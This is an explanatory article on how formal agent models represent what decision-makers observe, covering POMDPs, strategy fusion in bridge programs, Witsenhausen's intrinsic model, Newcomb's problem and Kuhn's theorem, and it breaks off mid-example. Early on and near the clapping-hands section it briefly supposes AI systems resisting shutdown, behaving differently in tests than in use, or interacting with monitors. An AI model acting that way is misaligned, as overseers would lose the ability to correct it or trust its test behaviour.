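# Representing what an AI can observe and condition on in formal models of agents

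## Strategies, information and the mistake of assuming too much knowledge

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists, control engineers and AI researchers use these models to work out what an agent will do, what it ought to do, and which outcomes people can rely on it to produce. Every such model includes, explicitly or implicitly, a set of strategies the agent could follow, which depends on what the agent can observe. A doctor who has no test for a disease cannot follow the strategy "treat the patients who have it and send the others home", so a model that allows this strategy will overstate what medicine can achieve.

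The same mistake matters in AI safety research. Whether a system would accept being shut down, or would behave the same in tests as in ordinary use, can depend on what the system and its overseers can observe when they act.

### The parts of a model

The *state* is the full condition of the world, including whatever the agent cannot see. An *action* is something the agent can do, and an *observation* is information it receives. A *payoff* (also called a reward or utility) is a number that measures how good a result is for the agent. The agent's *environment* is everything outside it, including other agents and chance. A *strategy*, which AI researchers more often call a policy, is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face. A strategy therefore contains much more than a plan does. For example, a chess player's strategy would include a reply to every position,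 even though most of those positions never arise.

AI researchers often combine these parts into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a payoff and an observation with incomplete information about the state. The agent therefore cannot base its action directly on the state. According to *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026), it has to compute the best action from its history, which consists of its past actions and observations. A *belief*, which lists the probability of each state given that history, is a sufficient summary of the history.

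### Information sets and the same-choice rule

An *information set* is a group of situations that a decision-maker cannot tell apart when it acts. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012) explain in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a player's information set in a card game contains every way the unseen cards might lie in the other hands. The player knows which set she is in, but not which situation in it is the actual one. Her opponents see different cards, so they group the same situations differently.

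The hidden fact may also be another agent's action. *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games* (Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, 2010) describes a game in which the first player moves left or right out of the second player's sight. The second player knows that the first has moved, but not which way, so "left" and "right" form one information set for the second player. The same actions must be available throughout an information set, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to work out which move had been made.

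From this follows the basic rule: a strategy must make the same choice in every situation within an information set. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, write it as a formula. Let H(s) be the set of histories that fit the information s, and let π(·|h) be the probabilities with which strategy π picks each action after history h. Then

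π(·|h) = π(·|h′) for all h and h′ in H(s).

The agent may choose at random, but it has to use the same probabilities across the whole set. A strategy that obeys this rule is *implementable*. With three actions and an information set of ten situations, there are 59,049 ways to assign an action to each situation, but only three assign the same action to all of them. Witsenhausen's information fields express the same limit in terms of the events a decision-maker knows about. Perfect recall is a separate property, which holds when an agent still knows at later decisions what it knew at earlier ones.

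### A patient, three treatments and a useless delay

Suppose a patient has condition A or condition B, each with probability one half, and the doctor cannot tell which. Treatment a has a payoff of 10 if the condition is A and −10 if it is B. Treatment b has the reverse payoffs. Treatment c has a payoff of 6 in both cases. The doctor may also wait a day before treating, which reduces the payoff by 1 and reveals nothing.

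| Course of action | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a now | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Give b now | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Give c now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then give a or b regardless | 9 or −11 | −11 or 9 | −1 |
| Wait, then give c | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, then give a in A and b in B | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The last row breaks the rule because it prescribes different treatments for "the patient has A" and "the patient has B", which still belong to one information set after the wait. The doctor should give c at once, which yields 6.

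Suppose a planner, a program that computes what to do, handles uncertainty by solving each condition as if it were known and then averaging the answers. For condition A, the best treatment after waiting is a, worth 10 minus 1 for the delay. For condition B, it is b, also worth 9 after the delay. The average is 9, and giving c now is worth only 6, so the planner recommends waiting, even though the doctor can actually achieve at most 5 that way.

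The planner's arithmetic is correct, and 9 would be the right value if waiting a day gave the doctor a perfect diagnosis. But the planner has solved a different problem, in which the doctor has more information. If a test gives the right answer with probability q, whichever condition the patient has, then waiting and treating according to the result has an expected value of 10q − 10(1 − q) − 1, or 20q − 11. That exceeds 6 only when q is above 0.85. The planner returns 9 for every value of q, even when the test is no better than a coin toss.

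The result is worse if the doctor can wait as often as she likes and runs the program again each morning. Nothing changes overnight, so the program makes the same comparison, 9 against 6, and recommends waiting another day. The patient never gets treatment, and the total penalty for waiting grows by 1 each day.

Behind the example stands a general inequality. Write p(s) for the probability of state s and u(s, x) for the payoff of action x in that state. Then

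Σₛ p(s) · maxₓ u(s, x) ≥ maxₓ Σₛ p(s) · u(s, x).

The agent picks the best action separately in each state on the left side, but must pick one action for all states on the right. In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 6, so a doctor should give up at most 4 for a perfect diagnosis. As long as the agent faces only chance, a planner that uses the left side when it should use the right can overvalue the agent's prospects but never undervalue them.

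### Strategy fusion

Researchers on game-playing programs call this error *strategy fusion*. The name comes from Ian Frank and David Basin, who published a long critique of bridge programs in 1998. Bridge players see only some of the cards, so these programs deal the unseen cards at random many times, solve each deal as though all the hands were visible, and choose the play with the best average score. This method is usually called Perfect Information Monte Carlo search. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call it "averaging over clairvoyancy" in their AI textbook.

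Frank and Basin showed that the method is prone to two kinds of error, however many deals it samples, as Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) recount in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*. These are strategy fusion and *non-locality*, which arises because an informed opponent influences which positions the game reaches. If an opponent who knows the cards would have won at once in one deal, then the fact that the game is still going is evidence that the deal is a different one. A program that solves each position by looking only at what can follow it will miss that evidence.

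Matthew Ginsberg's bridge program GIB, the strongest of its day, made the same mistake as the treatment planner. In *GIB*, Ginsberg (2001) describes a deal whose outcome depends on which of two opponents holds a certain queen. One line of play works if the first opponent has it, and another works if the second does. A third postpones the guess, and a fourth works wherever the queen is. The program solved each sampled deal as if it could see all the cards, so the later guess always came out right and the third line scored as a certain win. The program therefore picked at random between the third line and the fourth. In the treatment example, the safe option is worth less than a lucky guess, so the planner prefers the delay to the safe option.

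Frank, Basin and Matsubara tested the sampling method on a large database of bridge problems in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (1998). It solved 66% of them. Their new algorithm solved over 95% and exposed five mistakes in the expert text behind the database. These totals don't separate failures caused by strategy fusion from those caused by the method's other weaknesses. Ginsberg's own test gives a better idea of the kind of mistake involved. GIB solved 100 of 180 set problems in a commercial training program, against 33 for a rival, and most of its failures came from not combining several chances into one line of play that covers them all, as in the case of the queen.

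Yet GIB finished twelfth in a field of 34 leading card players at the 1998 world championships. Long and colleagues give part of the explanation for how a method with such a flaw could play so well. Strategy fusion changes the chosen move only if the right choice in some part of the game differs between the hidden situations and a surer, truly better option exists elsewhere. If treatment c had a value of 9.5, the planner above would give it immediately. It would still overvalue waiting, at 9 instead of 8.5, but the error would not harm the patient.

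How well the sampling method works also depends on how soon hidden facts come out. In trick-taking games every card played reveals something, so a program that treats the cards as visible is soon nearly right. For the German card game Skat, Long and colleagues compared the sampling method with a near-optimal solution on 3,000 games still undecided three tricks from the end. It lost 0.42 tournament points a deal. Only about 15% of games are undecided that late, so the average loss across all games is 0.063 points a deal, or some 11 points over a 180-deal tournament in which luck alone moves scores by hundreds. Treating the cards as visible does more harm in poker, because the hidden cards stay hidden until the end. In a three-card version where the second player should win about 0.056 bets a game, the sampling method lost 0.166 to an opponent that had worked out how to exploit it.

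Cowling and colleagues tried to fix the search itself by building a single tree whose nodes are information sets, so that the program cannot assign different moves to situations it won't be able to tell apart. Their method beat the older one in a version of noughts and crosses with invisible pieces, where strategy fusion is especially harmful. In the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu, the two methods did equally well, partly because the new tree had far more branches to search.

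### Planners that expect to see everything tomorrow

The flaw is not confined to games. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut for POMDPs known as QMDP. It first solves the problem as if the agent could see the state, which yields a value Q(s, x) for taking action x in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. It then averages over the agent's belief b:

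Q(b, x) ≈ Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, x).

The formula applies the same-choice rule to the present action, since it scores one x against all the states at once, but it doesn't apply the rule to any later action. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) describes this as a crude assumption that the agent will observe the state perfectly from the next step onwards. For the patient, the formula values waiting at ½ · 9 + ½ · 9 = 9, the same wrong answer as before.

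A planner of this sort also has no reason to look for information, because its values are calculated as if the information will arrive anyway. Suppose the doctor can also order a laboratory test that costs 2 and settles the diagnosis. The test's true value is 8, higher than that of any other option. QMDP values the test correctly, but it values waiting at 9 and so recommends waiting. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the general point about this family of planners, and adds that they do quite well when the actions that earn reward also happen to provide information. That is a fair reason to use the shortcut in practice, but not to treat its values as what the agent can achieve.

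### Giving the knowledge to the other side

The models discussed so far give the agent too much knowledge, which makes its prospects look too good. A model can also give the environment too much knowledge. Arjonilla and colleagues use a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player may leave and score −0.6, or secretly choose rock, paper or scissors. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. The second player cannot see the choice, so the three possible situations form a single information set. If both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, the first player averages 0, which is better than leaving.

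A planner that solves each situation separately lets the second player answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Playing now looks like a certain loss of 1, so the planner leaves and accepts −0.6. It gives up 0.6 because it plans against an opponent that could not exist under the rules. Cowling and colleagues note that a program that models simultaneous moves as sequential can make both errors in the same game, being too pessimistic when it plays the side listed first and too optimistic when it plays the side listed second.

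Parker and colleagues tested whether overrating an opponent is at least safer than underrating one. They compared two versions of a program in several games with hidden information, including kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces. One version assumed an opponent that always finds the most damaging move, which amounts to knowing in advance exactly what the program will do. The other assumed an opponent that moves at random. The version that assumed a random opponent did better in every game, and its lead grew as the experimenters reduced what the players could observe. A random opponent is also a poor model, and this result doesn't show that it would work well in other settings. But it is evidence that pessimism about what the other side knows can hurt performance, an issue that comes up again with worst-case environments.

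### Where the formal tools came from

The same-choice rule is older than any of these programs. The mathematician Harold Kuhn gave game trees with information sets their standard form in 1953. From the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak, joined by Roy Radner, studied organisations whose members share a goal but know different things. They collected the theory in a book in 1972. Between 1968 and 1975 the control engineer Hans Witsenhausen studied problems in which several controllers act on different measurements. He developed a model that starts from what each decision-maker knows and does not fix in advance who moves first.

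## Witsenhausen's intrinsic model: information first, order of play second

In 1971, Witsenhausen published what he called the intrinsic model. The modeller first specifies what each person can see, then works out from this whether there is any order in which the decisions could happen. Most formal models of decisions instead start with the order in which people move, then add what each person can see.

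Because the model does not fix the order in which agents act, it can describe impossible situations, such as two people who each wait to see what the other does before acting. A modeller can therefore use it to check whether the agents in a description could really have the information assigned to them.

### Agents, chance and information fields

*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) gives a modern definition of the intrinsic model with four parts: agents, chance, actions and information fields.

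An *agent* in this model makes exactly one decision, so somebody who decides on Monday and again on Tuesday counts as two agents. The person or firm behind one or more agents is called a *player*. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (Buchholtzer and De Lara, 2025) describes an electricity supplier that sets its prices once a year and a household that decides every day how much to consume. Its model has two players but 366 agents, one for the supplier and 365 for the household.

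Chance, which Witsenhausen's followers also call Nature, covers everything uncertain that nobody in the model decides, such as the weather or a patient's condition. Its possible states form a set Ω, and ω stands for one of them. Each agent a also has a set of actions, Uₐ. Multiplying all these sets together gives the *configuration space*:

H = Ω × U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ.

A configuration is a complete record of what happened, with one state of chance and one action for each agent. Without the option to wait, the treatment example has two conditions and three treatments, so there are six configurations.

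An *event* is a set of configurations, such as those in which the patient has A. An agent's information field is the collection of events that the agent can tell have happened or not when it acts. This collection must be closed under complements and unions, because an agent that knows whether an event has happened also knows whether it has failed to happen, and an agent that knows this about each of several events knows whether at least one has happened.

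In a finite model, a field amounts to a partition of the configuration space into cells. The agent knows only which cell contains the actual configuration. A doctor without a test has a single cell containing all six configurations. A doctor with a perfect test has two cells, one for each condition. Each cell contains all three treatments, because the doctor cannot consult her own choice while making it.

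A strategy is a function λₐ from configurations to actions, and it must be *measurable* with respect to the agent's field. For every action, the set of configurations that the strategy maps to that action must be an event the agent knows about. In a finite model, this is the same as requiring the strategy to be constant on each cell, as Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) show in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*. This is the same-choice rule with cells in place of information sets.

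An agent with m actions and k cells therefore has mᵏ strategies. The doctor has 3 without a test and 9 with one. Every agent, however little it knows, has the strategies that always pick the same action, because they are constant on every cell.

Fields are more useful when the actions form a continuum. Heymann and colleagues give the example of a bargaining game in which one agent offers a share between 0 and 1 and the other accepts or rejects it. The second agent might accept exactly those offers that lie in some set so irregular that no probability can be assigned to it. If the first agent then chose its offer at random, nobody could calculate an expected payoff. A suitable choice of field excludes such strategies. A modeller who cares only about the worst case needs no probabilities and can allow such strategies.

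### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice chooses top or bottom and Bob chooses left or right, with no chance involved. There are four configurations. If neither knows the other's action, each has one cell and two strategies, so there are four combinations of strategies.

If Alice can now see Bob's action, her field has two cells, one containing both configurations with "left" and the other both with "right". She has four strategies: always top, always bottom, top if left and bottom if right, or the reverse. Bob still has two strategies. Heymann and colleagues also add a coin toss that both agents see, which doubles each agent's number of cells.

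| What the agents know | Alice's cells | Bob's cells | Alice's strategies | Bob's strategies | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about each other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alice sees Bob's action | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Both see a coin toss, and Alice also sees Bob's action | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Each sees the other's action | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The second row implies, without stating it, that Bob moves first. Otherwise Alice would know about an action he had not yet taken. The same inference works for a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a decision and a follower responds. The leader's field contains at most events about chance, while the follower's field may also contain events about the leader's decision. Heymann and colleagues point out that these two conditions allow only one order of play, although neither refers to time.

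The definition permits the case in the bottom row, and each agent's strategies are ordinary when taken alone. A problem arises only when the two agents act together.

### From strategies to outcomes

A strategy takes a whole configuration as its input, and that configuration includes the very actions that the strategies are supposed to produce. To find out what happens, one has to solve a system of equations:

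uₐ = λₐ(ω, u) for every agent a,

where u is the list of everybody's actions. These are the *closed-loop equations*, with the actions on both sides. If Bob always goes left and Alice plays top in response to left, the equations have one solution, (top, left).

A model is *solvable* if its equations have exactly one solution for every state of chance and every combination of implementable strategies. Heymann and colleagues renamed this property *playability* in 2022 because they thought game theorists would find that word clearer.

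The case where each agent sees the other's action fails this test. Write 0 for top and left, and 1 for bottom and right. If each agent copies the other, then (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both solutions, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs. If Alice copies Bob while Bob does the opposite of Alice, there is no solution. In 12 of the 16 combinations, at least one agent ignores the other, and there is exactly one solution. Of the remaining four, two have two solutions and two have none.

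So the 16 combinations have 16 solutions in total, an average of one each. The same average holds in every finite model. For a fixed state of chance and any list of actions, one per agent, an agent with m actions takes its listed action on the cell containing that state and list in exactly 1/m of its strategies. If the agents have m₁, m₂, …, mₙ actions, the list therefore solves the equations for a fraction 1/(m₁m₂…mₙ) of all combinations. There are m₁m₂…mₙ such lists, so the average number of solutions per combination is exactly 1.

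It follows that the two kinds of failure always occur together. If some combination has more than one solution, another has none, and vice versa, so if every combination has at least one solution, each has exactly one. *Trading causal order for locality* (2022) has the same result for a physical setting where several parties exchange signals and nobody assumes that one of them comes first. *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025) calls a lack of solutions the grandfather antinomy, after the time traveller who prevents his own birth, and a surplus of solutions the bootstrap antinomy, in which something brings itself about.

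### What implies what

The simplest flaw a model can have is to let an agent see its own action before choosing it. *Absence of self-information* rules this out by requiring that an agent's field not separate two configurations that differ only in that agent's own action. Witsenhausen noted without proof that every solvable model has this property, and Heymann and colleagues give a short proof.

Suppose an agent a has self-information. Then there are two configurations, h′ and h″, with the same state of chance and the same actions by all other agents, and a can observe whether some event E holds, where E is true in h′ and false in h″. Let the other agents always take the actions they take in these two configurations, which they can do because constant strategies need no information. Let a take its action from h′ if E is true and its action from h″ if E is false. This strategy depends only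 on E, so a can implement it. Both h′ and h″ are consistent with these strategies, since a's strategy selects its h′ action in h′ and its h″ action in h″. The equations therefore have two solutions, so the model is not solvable. If a swaps its two responses, the equations have no solution.

The converse does not hold. When Alice and Bob each see the other's action, neither sees their own, but the model is still not solvable. Buchholtzer and De Lara sensibly include absence of self-information in the definition of the model, but this rules out only loops that run through a single agent, so they still have to assume solvability separately.

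*Causality*, in Witsenhausen's sense, is a stronger property. A model is causal if some rule orders the agents so that each agent's information depends only on chance and the actions of earlier agents. The order may differ between configurations. More exactly, among all configurations in which the same k agents come first in the same sequence, the kth agent's information may depend only on chance and the actions of the k − 1 agents before it. Chance and those actions must also determine whether it is the kth agent's turn.

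The order of play can depend on chance. Suppose Alice and Bob both see a coin toss. On heads Alice also sees Bob's action, so Bob acts first, and on tails Bob also sees Alice's action, so Alice acts first. The model is causal even though no single order works for both faces. With two actions each, Alice and Bob each have three cells and eight strategies, and each of the 64 strategy pairs leads to exactly one outcome for each face.

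Every causal model is solvable. The state of chance determines who moves first and what that agent knows, so the agent's strategy yields a single action. Chance and that action then determine who moves second and what the second agent knows, and so on until every agent has acted. Solvability in turn implies absence of self-information. Solvability does not imply causality, but a counterexample needs at least three agents.

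### The transparent box

Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle from decision theory, shows what these conditions are for. A person can take box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor predicted that the person would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a variant by Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent, so the person sees whether box B is full before choosing.

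Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and box B is full exactly when the person takes one box. The person has two cells, "full" and "empty", so they have four policies.

| Policy | Consistent outcomes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Full, takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Empty, takes both | $1,000 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | Full, takes one; or empty, takes both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
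| Take both if full, one if empty | None | None |

This is the case where Alice and Bob see each other's actions, with the predictor as the one who copies. There are two consistent outcomes if the person goes along with the box and none if they do the opposite. A modeller could also treat the predictor as a mechanism instead of an agent. The state of the box is then a function of the person's choice, so a person who sees the box sees their own choice before making it. This is self-information, so the proof above applies directly.

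*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that the trouble doesn't depend on causes that run backwards in time, or on causation at all. Take the purely statistical statement that the box is full in 99% of the cases where people take one box, and empty in 99% of the cases where they take both. A person who always takes both boxes when the box is full, and only one when it is empty, makes that statement false as well.

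Some philosophers respond by banning the awkward policies, a move that MacDermott and colleagues attribute to Christopher Meacham. Banning the policy of doing the opposite removes the case with no outcome but leaves the case with two outcomes. If the ban covers both policies, the person must either always take one box or always take both. Someone who cannot see into the box has the same two strategies, so the ban removes the information that made the problem interesting.

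MacDermott and colleagues prefer to let the prediction depend on the person's policy rather than their action. In Witsenhausen's terms, the choice of policy becomes an earlier decision by an agent with four actions and no information. The predictor sees which policy that agent chose and sets the box. The person at the box then applies the policy to what they see. Policy, box and action now come in a fixed order, so the model is causal. The predictor has four information cells, one for each policy, and therefore 16 strategies. Each of the 64 combinations of policy and predictor strategy has one outcome, even those where the predictor predicts badly.

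The predictor also needs a new rule, because it cannot fill the box exactly when the person takes one box if the person's policy is to do the opposite, however much it knows about that policy. In the repaired version, it fills the box if the policy is to take one box *on seeing a full box*. The policies in the table then yield $1,000,000, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $0. The person with the last policy gets $0 because they find an empty box and take only that.

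The repair changes the original problem in two ways. First, the predictor no longer forecasts what the person will do, only how the person would respond to one particular sight. The person who does the opposite therefore finds the box empty and takes only that box, which the original story ruled out. Second, the decision moves to the earlier choice of policy, so a person standing in front of a full box no longer decides whether to take the extra $1,000. A modeller can add a free decision at the box and keep the model causal, but then the predictor knows only about the earlier policy, and the free agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes whatever the predictor has done.

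The philosophical dispute is largely about which of these two models describes a rational person. Yudkowsky and Soares defend taking one box even when the million is visible. They argue that people who knew the problem was coming would commit in advance to taking one box, and that it is rational to act as one would have committed to act. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, somebody who takes only the million-dollar box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty wins $990,010 on average, while somebody who always takes both wins $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people who have considered the problem favour taking both, and that some of their opponents accept that a rational person may wish to have been bound beforehand.

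The intrinsic model shows that "the predictor knows what you will do, and you know what the predictor did" does not describe any decision problem until somebody says which of the two comes first, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two sides.

The example also shows a limit of the earlier claim that a better-informed agent can expect to do at least as well. That claim assumed that the agent faced only chance. Yudkowsky and Soares note that followers of evidential decision theory, who choose the action that would be the best news, would pay for a blindfold before seeing the transparent boxes. This is because they would take one box if they could not see inside and both if they could, and the predictor reacts to that difference.

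### The clapping-hands game

Witsenhausen gave an example of a solvable model that has no possible order of play. It has three agents, each with two actions. Heymann and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, Bob and Carol, who sit around a circular table with their eyes closed. Each reaches out one hand to the neighbour on the left or right. If two hands meet, the third person hears a clap.

Write 1 for reaching towards the next person in the circle Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice, and 0 for reaching towards the previous one. Alice hears a clap exactly when Bob reaches towards Carol and Carol reaches towards Bob, so the three signals are

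- for Alice: u_Bob · (1 − u_Carol)
- for Bob: u_Carol · (1 − u_Alice)
- for Carol: u_Alice · (1 − u_Bob).

Each person's field has two cells. The "clap" cell contains two of the eight configurations, and the "silence" cell contains the other six. Each person therefore has four strategies, and there are 64 combinations of strategies.

All 64 combinations of strategies lead to exactly one outcome. If all three people reach the same way round the table, no hands meet. Otherwise exactly one pair of hands meets, and the third person hears a clap. Suppose each person first does what their strategy prescribes for silence. If they all reach the same way round, nobody hears anything, and their actions form an outcome. If they don't, two hands meet and the third person, say Carol, hears the clap and does what her strategy prescribes for a clap. Her action cannot cause a second clap, because Alice and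 Bob have already reached towards each other. Those two still hear silence, so their strategies still prescribe the same actions, and this is an outcome too. Every combination therefore has at least one outcome, and by the counting argument it has exactly one. Heymann and colleagues check only the combinations in which everybody reacts to the clap, but the property also holds when some people ignore it.

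But the game can't begin. Before moving, Alice has to know whether Bob's and Carol's hands have met, Bob has to know the same about Carol and Alice, and Carol about Alice and Bob. The model is solvable but not causal, because the first player's information would have to depend on chance alone, and no player's does.

Solvability guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution, but not that the people at the table could reach it through a sequence of steps. A referee could collect the three strategies, solve the equations and tell everybody what to do, but the actions would then come from somebody who knows all the strategies, which is a different information structure.

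The game becomes playable in the ordinary sense if Alice's ears are blocked, so that her field has a single cell and she can go first. If she reaches towards Bob, she cannot touch Carol's hand, so Bob is certain to hear silence. A referee can report silence to Bob, take his move, and then let Carol hear whether he reached towards Alice. If Alice reaches towards Carol instead, Carol is certain to hear silence, so Carol goes second and Bob third. The model is now causal, with an order that depends on what Alice does, but Alice has two strategies instead of four.

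This matters for any model in which parts of a system react to one another. If a monitor responds to what a program does and the program responds to what the monitor does, the modeller has to say who acts on what, and when, even if there is always exactly one consistent pair of behaviours.

### Why game trees avoid the problem

Kuhn's game trees cannot express the clapping-hands game. In a tree, play starts at the root, and each action selects a branch that leads to the next decision. Any combination of strategies therefore determines one path from the root to an end point. The modeller specifies the order of play first, which guarantees solvability, and then groups points in the tree into information sets.

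This makes trees safer, and they are hard to improve on for following a game step by step. But they also force some arbitrary choices. If two people act at the same moment, a tree must put one of them first and then hide that move from the other. In the intrinsic model, each has a field with a single cell. The two approaches also divide up a decision-maker differently. When Alice sees Bob's action, a tree gives her two information sets, and Kuhn suggested imagining a separate agent at each. Witsenhausen treats her as one agent whose field has two cells.

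Heymann and colleagues argue that formulas on a product space are often easier to handle than groups of points in a tree, which must satisfy restrictive conditions. Their main evidence is a new proof of Kuhn's theorem about memory and randomisation, which they later extended to continuous actions. However, the modeller has to check properties that a tree would have guaranteed.

Causality plays roughly the role in Witsenhausen's model that the tree plays in Kuhn's. In *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, Andersland and Teneketzis give more general conditions than Witsenhausen's and suggest that these can determine exactly when a finite game has a tree. They also give examples of control problems in which every sequential policy is worse than some nonsequential policy. A modeller who fixes the sequence for convenience may therefore rule out the best available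 behaviour. For a system that somebody intends to build, the reasonable course is to let the order vary where the information allows it and to reject models in which no order is possible.

### Uses since 2020

Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier have also applied information fields to causal inference, the study of how intervening in a system would change it, given data about how it behaves when nobody intervenes. In the standard method, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Three rules, known as the do-calculus, convert questions about interventions into questions about the data.

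*Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) replaces the arrows of a causal graph with fields. Each variable becomes an agent, and its field contains the events that its value may depend on. Fields can specify dependence more precisely than arrows. Suppose Y depends on a binary variable X only when another binary variable, Z, equals 1. Arrows from X and Z to Y allow Y to respond to all four combinations of their values, while a field can limit Y to distinguishing three cases: Z = 0, Z = 1 with X = 0, and Z = 1 with X = 1.

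With this notation, Pearl's three rules reduce to a single check of whether two sets overlap. The usual test requires checking every path between two variables. The method also covers systems with feedback loops, which the standard diagrams exclude. In one such system, Heymann and colleagues find an independence between variables that an earlier method for loops missed. They caution that with loops the right theory may depend on whether the variables are discrete or continuous.

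*Universal Decision Models* (2021) is more abstract. It uses category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, to describe how information fields combine, when decisions have solutions, and how a group of agents can form a subsystem.

The 2025 work by Buchholtzer and De Lara, on demand response, is the most practical of these. *Demand response* means adjusting electricity use to suit the supply, for example by charging less at quiet times. The supplier is the leader and sets a peak and an off-peak price. The household is the follower and chooses what share of its consumption to move off-peak. Buchholtzer and De Lara split chance into three parts: the household's total demand, the supplier's production cost, and the household's reluctance to change its habits. The modeller then has to write down which of these each side observes.

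They restate several published pricing models in this form because the usual formulation, which nests one optimisation problem inside another, tends to leave the information unstated. They also apply the framework to a demand response programme in Thailand, starting with one supplier, one consumer and one time step, then adding more time steps and consumers.

Buchholtzer and De Lara put what an agent observes in its information field. They record what a player knows about another player's objectives and beliefs separately, as the data of the game. For example, a supplier may know how households weigh money against inconvenience but be unable to observe how reluctant a particular household is.

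Suppose a supplier saves 10 cents for each unit of electricity that a household moves off-peak, and pays a discount on each unit moved. The household moves its consumption if the discount at least matches its reluctance, which is 2 or 6 cents a unit with equal probability. A supplier that observes the reluctance offers a discount equal to it and gains 8 or 4 cents, an average of 6 cents a unit. A supplier that doesn't observe it must make the same offer to both kinds of household. It averages 4 cents whether it offers 2 cents, which gains 8 half the time, or 6 cents, which gains 4 every time. If the supplier can't observe the reluctance, a pricing model that leaves it in the supplier's information field would therefore overstate the supplier's gain by half.

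## Memory, perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

An agent that acts more than once may forget what it knew or did earlier. In 1953 Harold Kuhn showed how such forgetting limits what a player can achieve by randomizing its choices, and most game theorists have since assumed that players forget nothing. That assumption doesn't fit many AI systems, which may start each session with a blank memory, read only the latest part of a long record, or run as several copies that don't communicate.

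### Kuhn's trees and what a player remembers

In Kuhn's tree, every branching point belongs either to a player or to chance, and every end point has a payoff for each player. Kuhn divided each player's points into information sets and required that no play of the game pass through the same information set twice.

Perfect recall is a condition on a player's information sets. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define a player's experience at a point where she acts as the ordered list of the information sets she has been in and the actions she took there. She has perfect recall if her experience is the same at every point of each information set. If two points in one set have different experiences, she once had information that distinguished them and has since lost it.

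A card player who remembers every card she has seen and played has perfect recall, even though she never sees her opponents' hands. A doctor who reads a test result, orders a scan and then forgets the result doesn't have it, and neither does a doctor who can't remember which drug she gave first.

### Two ways of acting at random

A player using a *mixed strategy* randomly draws one complete deterministic strategy before play. A player using a *behavioural strategy* instead draws an action at random at each information set, independently of the other draws. Behavioural strategies are far easier to write down. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024 deterministic strategies, so specifying a mixed strategy takes 1,023 probabilities, while specifying a behavioural strategy takes 10.

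Kuhn's theorem is that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a simpler behavioural strategy that gives every end point of the tree the same probability, whatever the other players do. In all of Kuhn's trees, a player can also replace any behavioural strategy with an equivalent mixed one, even without perfect recall, because she can make the draws for all her information sets in advance.

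The proof constructs the behavioural strategy directly. Let μ be the mixed strategy and I an information set. Let R(I) be the deterministic strategies that choose all of the player's own actions on the way to I. At I, she should take action a with probability

b(a | I) = μ(strategies in R(I) that choose a at I) / μ(R(I)).

If μ(R(I)) is 0, her own choices never lead to I, so we can assign any probabilities to her actions there. When we multiply these fractions along a path through the tree, each numerator cancels the next denominator, because the strategies that lead to her next information set are exactly those that lead to the current one and choose the path's action there. The product is the total probability, under μ, of the deterministic strategies that fit the whole path.

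The formula depends on perfect recall through R(I). With perfect recall, the player's experience is the same at every point of I, so the same strategies lead to all of them. Without it, different strategies could lead to different points of I, and the formula would give different probabilities at each, although the player has to use the same probabilities throughout I.

### A penalty taker who forgets

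*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty kick in which this happens. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle, then picks again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. She gets a proper shot only if the two choices agree. The goalkeeper dives left or right without knowing what she chose. A goal counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

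Suppose the shooter tosses a coin before the match and plays "left, left" on heads and "right, right" on tails. This is a mixed strategy. Her choices always agree, and she scores half the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives.

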